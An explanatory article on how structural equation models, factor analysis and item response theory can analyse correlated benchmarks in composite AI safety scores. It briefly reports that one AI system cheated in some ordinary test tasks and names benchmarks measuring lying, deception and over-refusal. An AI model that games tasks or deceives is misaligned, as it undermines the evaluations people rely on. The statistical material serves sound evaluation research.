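# Structural equation models and composite AI safety scores: correlated benchmarks, latent variables and aggregation bias

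## Composite safety scores and why their parts are correlated

A composite safety score sums up how safely an AI system behaves by averaging its results on several tests into a single number. It appeals to buyers, journalists and policymakers mostly because they can read it without knowing much about the tests. But the tests overlap. A system that does well on one often does well on another, and some safety tests reward good reasoning. Structural equation modelling is a statistical method for working out what overlapping tests have in common. An analyst proposes one or more unobserved quantities, called latent variables, that might produce the scores, then checks whether the correlations among the scores fit the proposal.

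### How makers build a composite

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. An item might be a request for help with a phishing email, and the rule might award 1 for a refusal and 0 for help. The benchmark score is then the share of requests the system refuses. A suite is a group of benchmarks that one team runs on the same systems. A composite is a weighted sum or average of the scores in a suite.

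HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five benchmarks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) chose published benchmarks to cover six categories of risk, including violence, fraud and discrimination, starting from a list that earlier researchers had compiled from AI developers' acceptable use policies. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests that a system should refuse, and those in SimpleSafetyTests are short and blatant. AnthropicRedTeam collects testers' attempts to draw out bad behaviour. XSTest mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that sound alarming, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim both run from an explosion, and the system is asked who planted the bomb, which the passage doesn't reveal.

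The Risk Index from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*), launched around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, is broader. Its six tests cover help with dual-use virology, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a system's safeguards), lying under pressure, deception in text-based scenarios, harmful actions in text adventure games, and overconfidence on hard academic questions. The safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI systems, is much narrower (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It excludes bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. Overconfident answers to academic questions therefore worsen a system's score on the Risk Index but don't affect its score on the other two composites.

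Makers of composite scores also have to put the parts on a common scale, with higher values meaning the same thing on each. For BBQ, Kaiyom and colleagues use the share of correct answers. For the other four benchmarks, they average the grades that two AI systems, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, give each reply. Every score then runs from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer. The Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, with lower meaning safer, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score at launch, 33.6. Refusals are harder to score because a system that refused every request would get full marks on a test made up only of harmful ones. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate at which the system answers harmless ones.

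HELM Safety and the Risk Index use plain averages, which is also a choice of weights. BBQ has 58,492 questions and SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, but each makes up a fifth of the HELM Safety score. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight than helpful answers because it considers the harms in its index so grave.

Composites that include the same benchmark may run it differently. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry on the benchmark, the HELM team puts each harmful request to the system directly, whereas the original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 methods of attack and uses a different judge. Such differences can change how systems rank. When Kaiyom and colleagues added one automated attack to the HarmBench prompts, safety scores fell by about 26 per cent on average, but GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.90 to 0.60 while GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.85 to 0.77, which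 put GPT-4o mini ahead.

An alternative to a composite score is to publish its parts separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a security start-up, lists results benchmark by benchmark on its front page. Readers can see that Google's Gemini 4 Neon complied with 5.7 per cent of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and cheated in 8.0 per cent of ordinary tasks, and can decide which matters more. But the cheating figure is itself an average over 25 scenarios. Some aggregation is hard to avoid, and combining scenarios within a benchmark raises the same questions as combining benchmarks.

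### Variance, correlation and standardisation

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved the following HELM Safety scores for six systems in November 2025. The last two rows give the mean and standard deviation of each column.

| System | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
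| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| *Mean* | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| *Standard deviation* | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

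Variance measures how far scores spread around their mean. On HarmBench, the six systems' scores differ from the mean of 0.68 by +0.24, +0.30, −0.03, −0.02, −0.28 and −0.21. The squares of these differences add up to 0.271. Dividing by 5, one less than the number of systems, gives a variance of 0.054, and its square root, 0.23, is the standard deviation. The variance of XSTest is about 300 times smaller because all six systems score between 0.95 and 0.99.

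Covariance extends the idea to two benchmarks at once. For each system, multiply its distance from the mean on one benchmark by its distance on the other, then add up the products and divide by 5. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests have a covariance of 0.0055. The positive sign means that systems above average on one tend to be above average on the other, but the size is hard to read because it depends on how widely each set of scores is spread. Pearson correlation removes that dependence:

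r = covariance(x, y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 0.79 for HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, and 0.08 for HarmBench and XSTest. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the systems' ranks instead of their scores, so it measures only how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the systems. It is 0.93 for HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. These figures come from six systems, which are far too few to support any conclusion. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval around the Pearson figure of 0.79 runs from just below zero to 0.98.

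A standardised score is a system's raw score minus the benchmark's mean, divided by the benchmark's standard deviation. It measures how many standard deviations the system lies from the average of its panel, the set of systems under comparison. Standardising can considerably change how a system's results compare. Grok-4 falls 0.28 below the mean on HarmBench and only 0.06 below it on SimpleSafetyTests, but its standardised score is −1.2 on HarmBench and −1.9 on SimpleSafetyTests, where few other systems do badly.

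HELM Safety puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not standardise their spreads. Its average therefore ranks these six systems almost exactly as HarmBench alone would. Kaiyom and colleagues warned in 2024 that the top systems' high scores might mean the tests had become too easy, and the scores in four of the five columns now support that warning. Correlations that involve those columns depend on differences of one or two hundredths.

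### Why two benchmarks correlate

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 systems and estimated each system's ability on each benchmark. The ability estimates for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both collections of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. The natural explanation is that both benchmarks measure the same trait, how readily a system refuses. A composite that included both would count much the same thing twice.

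A shared trait can also make two benchmarks negatively correlated. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a system scores by answering them. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench lie between −0.67 and −0.77, even though a higher score is better on all three. When developers make a system more cautious, its HarmBench score rises and its OR-Bench-Hard score falls, so the two changes partly cancel in a plain average.

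General capability is another possible cause of the correlation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 systems on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Accuracy on BBQ, nominally a measure of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. To answer a BBQ item correctly, a system has to work out what the passage supports and what it leaves open, so a system that reads carelessly will lose marks even if it has no prejudice. HELM Safety uses BBQ accuracy, which is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a system.

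Benchmarks can also correlate because they share a format or a judge. Desai and colleagues found cases in which benchmarks with a common format, such as multiple choice, correlate more strongly than benchmarks on a common subject. If GPT-4o grades a certain style of reply leniently, systems that write in that style score higher on four of the five HELM Safety benchmarks at once. Judges do differ in how they handle the same replies. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried several judges on one system's HarmBench replies, GPT-4o returned a usable grade every time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 73 per cent of the time. Refusals to grade harmful text caused most of the judging failures they saw.

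Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report a correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench, which tests the refusal of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which tests what they call contextual harm. They take this as a sign of a common ability, but it could also reflect a common scoring method. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the reply. A system that declines in an unusual way could do badly on both for that reason alone, and the correlation by itself cannot rule this out.

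Training data can also make benchmark scores correlate. Public benchmark items can end up in the text developers train on, and developers may also use similar collections of harmful prompts to teach refusal. A system trained on such material will tend to score better on every benchmark that resembles it, without necessarily being safer elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its items private to prevent this.

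Finally, the systems in a panel are often related. Five of the 24 systems in the first HELM Safety panel were versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. Suppose a panel held ten close variants of one cautious system and ten of one reckless system. Any two benchmarks on which the two originals differ would correlate almost perfectly across the twenty, although the evidence would amount to little more than two observations. The 53 systems that Desai and colleagues study belong to 31 families, so they resample whole families instead of single systems when they estimate the uncertainty of their correlations. This makes the margin of error more realistic but does not explain why the members of a family score alike.

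### Construct validity

A construct is the concept a score is supposed to measure, such as truthfulness, bias or safety. Construct validity is the degree to which the score measures that concept. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat it as whether a measure captures what is important about the thing under study. Twenty-nine experts took part in their review of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The researchers found recurring weaknesses in the concepts being measured, the tasks chosen to represent them and the scoring of answers, and concluded that these weaknesses undermine claims based on the results.

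Correlations offer a partial check on what a benchmark measures. A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with those of other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with measures of different constructs. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out this approach in 1959. In their design, researchers measure every trait by every method, so they can distinguish agreement about a trait from agreement due to a method. Sets of AI benchmarks seldom have this structure, so Desai and colleagues had to group theirs by the concept each was supposed to measure, then compare correlations within and between groups.

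The results were poor on both counts. Safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept often correlated only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, with a reasoning benchmark often correlating as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. Desai and colleagues caution that two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is faulty or because their makers had different but equally reasonable ideas of bias, and that there has been no trusted benchmark to check the others against.

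This uncertainty about the parts carries over to the composite. It may measure a disposition to behave safely, a readiness to refuse, general capability, or some blend of these with a judge's scoring habits. It may be impossible to tell which from the scores alone, since quite different explanations of the correlations may predict the same numbers.

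## How a structural equation model infers latent variables

An analyst can compare explanations of a set of correlations only if each explanation makes definite predictions. In structural equation modelling, the analyst gets those predictions by writing each explanation as equations.

The method has two main roots, which Tarka (2017) traces in *An overview of structural equation modeling*. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that scores on quite different mental tests correlate because every test draws on one general ability as well as an ability specific to that test. The geneticist Sewall Wright later developed path analysis, in which arrows stand for assumed causes and the analyst works out the correlations they imply. In the 1970s the statistician Karl Jöreskog combined the two approaches in one general model and provided a program, LISREL, for fitting it.

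### The equations

The measurement part of the model links the indicators to the latent variables:

y = Λη + ε

For any one system, y is the list of its scores and η (eta) is the list of its values on the latent variables. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings, with a row for each indicator and a column for each latent variable. A loading is how much an indicator changes when the latent variable rises by one unit. The residuals, ε (epsilon), cover everything else that affects a score, such as the wording of the prompts or how the judge tends to score. With a single latent variable, the equation for HarmBench might be HarmBench score = 0.8 × readiness to refuse + residual. This form assumes standardised scores; raw scores would also need a constant in each equation.

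The structural part describes what influences the latent variables:

η = Bη + Γx + ζ

B (capital beta) holds the effects of latent variables on one another, which is why η appears on both sides. Γ (capital gamma) holds the effects of observed causes, x, and ζ (zeta) is the variation these causes don't explain. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) used the logarithm of a system's parameter count as x and let it affect five latent capabilities. Suppose a one-standard-deviation increase in size raises reasoning by 0.7 standard deviations, and a one-standard-deviation increase in reasoning raises truthfulness by 0.5. If size affects truthfulness only through reasoning, the correlation between size and truthfulness should be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The direction of each effect is an assumption, and Kearns warns that his model does not support causal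 conclusions.

Factor analysis uses the measurement part alone and leaves open why the latent variables correlate. It predicts the variances and covariances of the indicators as follows:

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

Σ (capital sigma) is the predicted table of variances and covariances. Φ (phi) is the same kind of table for the latent variables, and Θ (capital theta) is the one for the residuals. The raised T means that the rows and columns of Λ are swapped. The formula assumes that the residuals are unrelated to the latent variables. Analysts usually also set every covariance in Θ to zero, which assumes that the latent variables account for all the covariance between indicators.

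This formula does not include any system's value of the latent variable η, so an analyst can estimate the loadings without first knowing those values.

### Loadings from three correlations

Suppose a panel of systems takes three refusal benchmarks, and the correlations are r₁₂ = 0.72, r₁₃ = 0.63 and r₂₃ = 0.56. The analyst proposes that one latent variable, readiness to refuse, accounts for all three. It has no natural unit, so the analyst sets its variance to 1. If the scores are also standardised and the residuals unrelated, each correlation is simply the product of two loadings:

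r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃, r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels λ₂ and λ₃:

λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

So λ₁ is 0.9. In the same way, λ₂² is 0.72 × 0.56 / 0.63 = 0.64 and λ₃² is 0.63 × 0.56 / 0.72 = 0.49, which gives loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that comes from the latent variable. That share is 81 per cent for benchmark 1, with the other 19 per cent left to the residual, and 49 per cent for benchmark 3.

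So far this is a weak test, because the three loadings are calculated from the same three correlations they predict. The predictions therefore match the data whether or not the explanation is true. The calculation sometimes fails. If r₂₃ had been 0.40, λ₁² would have been 1.13, giving benchmark 1 an impossible residual variance of −0.13. But most sets of three positive correlations give plausible loadings, and the arithmetic doesn't show that "readiness to refuse" is the right name for the latent variable.

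### What a fourth benchmark adds

If a fourth benchmark has a loading of 0.6, the model predicts correlations of 0.54 with benchmark 1, 0.48 with benchmark 2 and 0.42 with benchmark 3. Suppose the first two predictions are exactly right but the observed r₃₄ is 0.62.

The extra 0.20 is the covariance between benchmark 3's and benchmark 4's residuals. Dividing it by their standard deviations, √0.51 and √0.64, gives a residual correlation of 0.35. The two benchmarks share something besides readiness to refuse. For example, they might both score replies by string matching, as AdvBench and Health-ORSC do.

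However, the same six correlations also follow from loadings of 0.74, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.73, with a residual covariance of 0.23 between benchmarks 1 and 2 and none between 3 and 4. We can tell from the data that one latent variable is not enough, but not which pair has the extra connection. A fifth benchmark whose residual is unrelated to the others would settle this, and checking how the four benchmarks score replies might too. The next section covers some ambiguities of this kind that are harder to remove.

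### Estimation

With real data, no set of loadings reproduces every correlation exactly. In his guide to *lavaan*, his free software package, Rosseel describes estimation as bringing Σ, the table of variances and covariances implied by the model, as close as possible to S, the observed table. The main estimation methods differ in how they define closeness.

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable, on the assumption that the scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. In practice the software minimises this quantity:

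F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

Here p is the number of indicators, the vertical bars stand for the determinant of a matrix, and tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. F is zero when Σ equals S and grows as the difference between them increases.

If the analyst fits one latent variable to the four benchmarks and allows no shared residuals, maximum likelihood gives loadings of 0.86, 0.79, 0.75 and 0.66. If the extra connection is between benchmarks 3 and 4, their true loadings are 0.7 and 0.6. The fitted loadings then overstate how well both benchmarks measure readiness to refuse, because the model can explain the correlation between them only through the latent variable. It still predicts an r₃₄ of only 0.50.

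Single test items need different treatment because a system usually either passes or fails them. Suppose 90 per cent of systems pass one item, 10 per cent pass another, and every system that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. The two sets of results agree as closely as the pass rates allow, yet their Pearson correlation is only 0.11. A factor analysis of such correlations may therefore group items by difficulty rather than by content.

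Analysts usually handle pass/fail results with the tetrachoric correlation. This assumes that a continuous tendency lies behind each result and that a system passes when its tendency exceeds some threshold, then estimates the correlation between the tendencies. Diagonally weighted least squares squares the gap between each tetrachoric correlation and the value the model predicts, divides by that correlation's sampling variance, and minimises the total, so precise correlations count for more than noisy ones. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used this method on the answers of more than 4,000 systems to the items of six benchmarks. They also fitted the same models by a likelihood method that works directly from the answers, so that their conclusions wouldn't depend on one estimator.

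Very easy items are a problem for both kinds of correlation. Liu, Liu and Okech (2026), in *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA*, note that such estimates become unstable when very few respondents fall into one of the response categories. Safety benchmarks contain many items that nearly every system passes.

### Measures of fit

After the software finds the best parameter values, the analyst has to judge whether the remaining misfit matters. The table applies the four usual measures of fit to the one-factor model of the four benchmarks, for a panel of N = 100 systems. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters, here 10 − 8 = 2. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no indicators correlate.

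| Measure | Formula | Customary threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (χ²) | N × F | p-value above 0.05 | 9.7 (p = 0.008) |
| Comparative fit index (CFI) | 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀) | at least 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) | √[(χ² − df) / (N × df)] | at most 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) | square root of the average squared gap between observed and predicted values | at most 0.08 | 0.05 |

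The model passes on CFI and SRMR but fails on chi-square and RMSEA. Chi-square tests whether the model is exactly right, and if it were, a value this high would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. CFI compares the model with a baseline that has no correlations, and here any model with a common factor is a vast improvement on that baseline. RMSEA is high because it spreads the misfit over only two degrees of freedom. SRMR averages over all ten entries in the table of variances and correlations, so the one large gap, 0.12 for benchmarks 3 and 4, has little effect on it.

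The test result also depends on the number of systems in the panel. With the same correlations from only 30 systems, chi-square would be 2.9 (p = 0.23), so the test would not reject the model. With several thousand systems, it would reject a model for errors too small to matter.

The usual thresholds for CFI, RMSEA and SRMR come from simulations that Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler published in 1999. In *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023) object that those simulations covered only models with three factors and five indicators per factor, whereas researchers apply the thresholds to almost every kind of model. Factors other than errors in the model also affect fit measures. In earlier simulations that Groskurth and colleagues review, weighted least squares generally gave better CFI and RMSEA values than maximum likelihood did,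 whether the model was right or wrong. When a model was wrong, higher loadings tended to make its RMSEA and SRMR worse. The same modeling error could therefore produce worse RMSEA and SRMR values for a suite of precise benchmarks than for a suite of noisy ones.

An alternative to fixed fit thresholds is to set them for each study. The analyst assumes that the model is correct, simulates many datasets with the same sample size, loadings and estimator, and rejects the model only if its fit is worse than in, say, 95 per cent of the simulations. Liu and colleagues did this for questionnaires with rarely used response categories. With a weighted least squares estimator, the average CFI threshold was 0.88 for 250 respondents and loadings of 0.5, but 0.998 for 1,000 respondents and loadings of 0.8. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would be too strict in the first case and too lax in the second. Their average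 RMSEA thresholds were all 0.043 or lower, so the customary 0.06 was too lax in every case.

Fixed thresholds are useful because an analyst can't adjust them after seeing the results, but researchers differ on which thresholds to use. Kearns, for example, accepts a CFI of 0.90 and an RMSEA of 0.10. Thresholds derived from simulations also don't transfer easily to AI. The smallest sample Liu and colleagues simulated was 250, larger than any of the safety panels described so far. Their simulated respondents were also unrelated to one another, whereas a panel of AI models can include close relatives, such as five versions of Llama.

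Hardy and colleagues therefore add two checks of their own. They test how well each model predicts answers held out from fitting. They also shuffle the labels that assign items to benchmarks and refit the model. If it fits about as well with shuffled labels, its good fit comes from its flexibility and provides little evidence about the benchmarks.

### Modification indices

A modification index estimates how far chi-square would fall if the analyst freed one parameter that the model fixes at zero. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 per cent level. In the example, freeing either the residual covariance between benchmarks 1 and 2 or the one between benchmarks 3 and 4 would reduce chi-square from 9.7 to zero.

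A large modification index is evidence that a restriction is wrong, but the cause can't be read from the index. Hardy and colleagues point out that two items may have a residual correlation because their content overlaps, or because some systems handle a certain answer format badly. Some indices will also be large by chance. Twenty indicators form 190 pairs, and about ten of those would pass the 5 per cent threshold even if the model were correct. An analyst who keeps freeing parameters until the fit looks good needs to test the resulting model on a new panel.

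### Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis

In exploratory factor analysis, every indicator may load on every factor. The analyst chooses only the number of factors, often by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Many different sets of loadings then fit the data equally well. The software rotates the solution to make it easier to interpret, typically with a few large loadings for each factor and the rest near zero, and the analyst then names the factors.

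In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which loadings are zero, so misfit can show where the model is wrong. Suppose the analyst allows BBQ to load only on a bias factor, but answering its questions also takes careful reading. BBQ will then correlate with reasoning benchmarks more strongly than the model predicts. This test is much weaker if the analyst chose the zero loadings by exploring the same data.

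### Rival structures

Confirmatory analysis is most useful for comparing several models of the same scores. For a suite with three benchmarks each for refusal, bias and honesty, a path diagram of each model shows the nine benchmarks as boxes and the latent variables as circles. Straight arrows run from cause to effect, and a curved line joins two latent variables that correlate for reasons the model doesn't specify.

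| Structure | Diagram | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Three circles, each with arrows to its own three boxes | λᵢλⱼ | 0 |
| One factor | One circle with arrows to all nine boxes | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼ |
| Correlated factors | Three circles with arrows to their own boxes, and curved lines between the circles | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼφ |
| Second-order | One circle at the top with arrows to three circles, each with arrows to its own boxes | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼγₐγᵦ |
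| Bifactor | One circle with arrows to all nine boxes, and three separate circles with arrows to their own boxes | gᵢgⱼ + sᵢsⱼ | gᵢgⱼ |

Every latent variable has a variance of 1. The letters i and j stand for two benchmarks, φ is the correlation between their factors, and γₐ and γᵦ are the loadings of those factors on the general factor above them. In the bifactor model, g is a benchmark's loading on the general factor and s is its loading on its narrower factor.

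These structures imply different things about AI systems. If the factors are independent, knowing how readily a system refuses does not help predict how biased it is. If there is only one factor, the correlations between benchmarks do not depend on whether they are labelled "refusal", "bias" or "honesty". The other three structures fall between these two.

The second-order and bifactor models are easy to confuse because both have a general factor. In the second-order model, the general factor affects a benchmark only through a narrower trait, such as refusal. If refusal has loading γ on the general factor, a benchmark with loading λ on refusal responds to the general factor with strength λγ and to the rest of the refusal trait with strength λ√(1 − γ²). The ratio of these strengths is the same for every refusal benchmark. The bifactor model drops this restriction, so one refusal benchmark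 can depend mostly on the general factor and another mostly on the narrower one. Because the bifactor model always fits at least as well as the second-order model, a slightly better fit is weak evidence for it.

With only three groups, the data can't distinguish the second-order model from one with correlated factors. The three correlations between factors determine the three values of γ, just as three correlations between benchmarks determined three loadings, so the two models make identical predictions. Testing one against the other requires a fourth group.

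### Factor scores

So far the calculations have described the benchmarks. To rank systems, an analyst also has to estimate where each one stands on the latent variable. The most common estimate, the regression score, is

η̂ = ΦΛᵀΣ⁻¹y

With one factor and unrelated residuals, each indicator gets a weight proportional to its loading divided by its residual variance. For the original three benchmarks, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the formula becomes

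η̂ = 0.59y₁ + 0.28y₂ + 0.17y₃

Benchmark 1 gets more than three times the weight of benchmark 3 because it has less noise. A system with standardised scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 has a factor score of 0.65 and a plain average of 0.33.

The factor score is an estimate with a standard error of 0.35, so the 95 per cent range for this system runs from about −0.05 to 1.34, even though the benchmarks are good by most standards. Regression scores also lean towards the panel's average. Bartlett's method removes that tendency but gives noisier estimates. The weights don't matter much when the one-factor model is right. Across the panel, the factor score correlates with the latent variable at 0.94, and the plain average correlates with it at 0.92. Averages cause more serious problems when the model is wrong.

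### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis also reduces many scores to a few, and people often treat it as a kind of factor analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the indicators that has the largest possible variance when the squared weights must add up to 1. It summarizes the scores but does not model what produced them.

Kearns describes principal component analysis as a factor model with the residuals set to zero. It therefore counts everything that affects a benchmark, including odd formatting or a badly worded prompt, as part of the supposed capability. The three refusal benchmarks have loadings of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83 on the first component, compared with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the factor. The component accounts for 76 per cent of the total variance and the factor for 65 per cent. The larger figure does not mean that the component explains the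 benchmarks better, since multiplying its loadings for benchmarks 2 and 3 gives 0.73, well above their actual correlation of 0.56.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) applies the same idea to single items. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability that a system passes item j:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(η − bⱼ)])

Here η is the system's value on the latent variable. The difficulty, bⱼ, is the value at which a system has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, aⱼ, determines how sharply the probability of passing rises around that point. For an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a system at 0 passes 12 per cent of the time and a system at 2 passes 88 per cent. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, the figures are 38 and 62 per cent, so the item is much less useful for telling the two systems apart.

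Discrimination in IRT corresponds to a loading in factor analysis. Hardy and colleagues cite a 1987 proof by Yoshio Takane and Jan de Leeuw that the two methods are mathematically equivalent for pass/fail items. The proof applies to a version of IRT that uses a normal curve, which the logistic curve above approximates very closely. The discrimination a is about 1.7λ / √(1 − λ²), where λ is the loading, so a loading of 0.8 corresponds to a discrimination of about 2.3.

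Analysts can extend the formula in several ways. For multiple-choice items, a third parameter sets a floor for lucky guesses, such as 0.2 when there are five options. Hardy and colleagues use a bifactor version, in which the chance of passing depends on a general factor and on a second factor specific to the benchmark:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(aⱼ₀η₀ + aⱼₖηₖ − bⱼ)])

The subscript 0 marks the general factor, and k marks the factor for the benchmark that contains the item. In this version, bⱼ is no longer the point on a single scale where the chances are even, because a system can make up for a low value on one factor with a high value on the other.

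## When the equations have no unique solution

In the example of four refusal benchmarks, an analyst could reproduce the correlations exactly by letting either benchmarks 3 and 4 or benchmarks 1 and 2 share something besides readiness to refuse. If the analyst allows both connections rather than choosing one, the equations have infinitely many exact solutions. For example, the original loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying the first two by 0.9 and dividing the other two by 0.9 gives new loadings of 0.81, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.67. These predict the same six correlations if the residual covariance is 0.14 between benchmarks 1 and 2 and 0.10 between benchmarks 3 and 4. Using 0.95 or any other number near 0.9 also works.

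*A General Theorem and Proof for the Identification of Composed CFA Models* (Bee, Koch and Eid, 2025) uses a definition in which a model is identified if two different sets of parameter values never imply the same table of variances and covariances. The definition treats that table as perfectly known, so the number of systems tested doesn't affect whether a model is identified. Testing more systems makes the estimates from an identified model more precise, but if the model is not identified, it only helps estimate the correlations that all the rival solutions reproduce.

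Software may still print one of the solutions as if it were the only one. Bee and colleagues warn that repeated analyses of the same data with the same model can then lead to different conclusions. SAS's *Introduction to Structural Equation Modeling with Latent Variables* describes a practical check, which is to rerun the estimation from different starting values. If the fit stays the same but the loadings change, the model is probably not identified.

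### Counting equations and unknowns

A set of p indicators has p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances, and each gives one equation. A one-factor model has a loading and a residual variance for each indicator, which makes 2p unknowns.

| Indicators | Equations | Unknowns | Degrees of freedom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | Not identified |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Exactly identified, cannot be tested |
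| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | Identified and testable |

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.56, their loadings on a single factor could be 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.95 and 0.59, or any other pair with the same product. A third benchmark determines the loadings, and a fourth lets us test whether a single factor fits. If it does, the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are equal, because each is the product of all four loadings. In the refusal example they are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.30, so one factor is not enough.

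TIBCO's software manual *Model Identification* notes that a model can have enough equations and still lack a unique solution. The neutral model at the start of this section has ten equations and ten unknowns, but it forces r₁₃r₂₄ to equal r₁₄r₂₃ whatever the loadings are, so one equation repeats what the others imply.

Analysts therefore also use rules about how indicators are distributed across factors. Kenny (2012), in *Identification*, asks for at least three indicators per factor with uncorrelated residuals, or two if they also correlate with an indicator of another factor. For some models with uncorrelated factors, *Sparse Bayesian factor analysis when the number of factors is unknown* (2023) gives a stricter rule that requires at least three indicators for each factor, five for any two factors together, seven for any three, and so on.

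A factor with a single indicator needs outside information. BBQ is the only bias benchmark in HELM Safety, so an analyst who wants a bias factor has to supply BBQ's residual variance. If repeated runs suggested a reliability of 0.9, the analyst would set the residual variance of the standardised score to 0.1. The analyst could then estimate the model, but the bias factor would include all stable variation in BBQ scores, including variation in how carefully models read the questions.

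### The scale of a latent variable

In the equation HarmBench score = 0.8 × readiness to refuse + residual, the loading of 0.8 depends on the unit chosen for readiness. If the analyst halves the unit, every system's readiness value doubles, the loading drops to 0.4 and the predicted scores stay the same. Both versions fit any data equally well, so the analyst has to set the unit by convention.

One convention sets the factor's variance to 1, as in the examples so far. Another sets the loading of one benchmark, called the marker variable, to 1, which gives the factor that benchmark's units. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 then become 1, 0.89 and 0.78, and the factor's variance becomes 0.81. Both versions predict a correlation of 0.72 between the first two benchmarks. *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (2025) compared such conventions on simulated answers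 with three response categories, and they tied for best fit in at least 93 per cent of the datasets. But the marker has to correlate with the factor's other indicators, or the estimates become unstable.

The direction of the scale is also arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every loading turns readiness to refuse into readiness to comply, and the model fits equally well. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show that correlations between factors don't depend on the unit, so analysts can compare them across choices of unit. But they can't say that one system is "twice as ready to refuse" as another, because the zero point is also a convention.

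### Two factors with two benchmarks each

Suppose a suite has two bias benchmarks, 1 and 2, and two honesty benchmarks, 3 and 4. Neither pair could support a factor alone. Together they can, because the correlations between the pairs supply the missing equations. If φ is the correlation between the two factors, then r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃φ and r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃φ. Here φ cancels, and the formula for three benchmarks of a single factor still holds:

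λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃

This works for every value of φ except zero. If the factors are uncorrelated, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Statisticians call such a model generically identified because it has a unique solution at all but a negligible set of parameter values.

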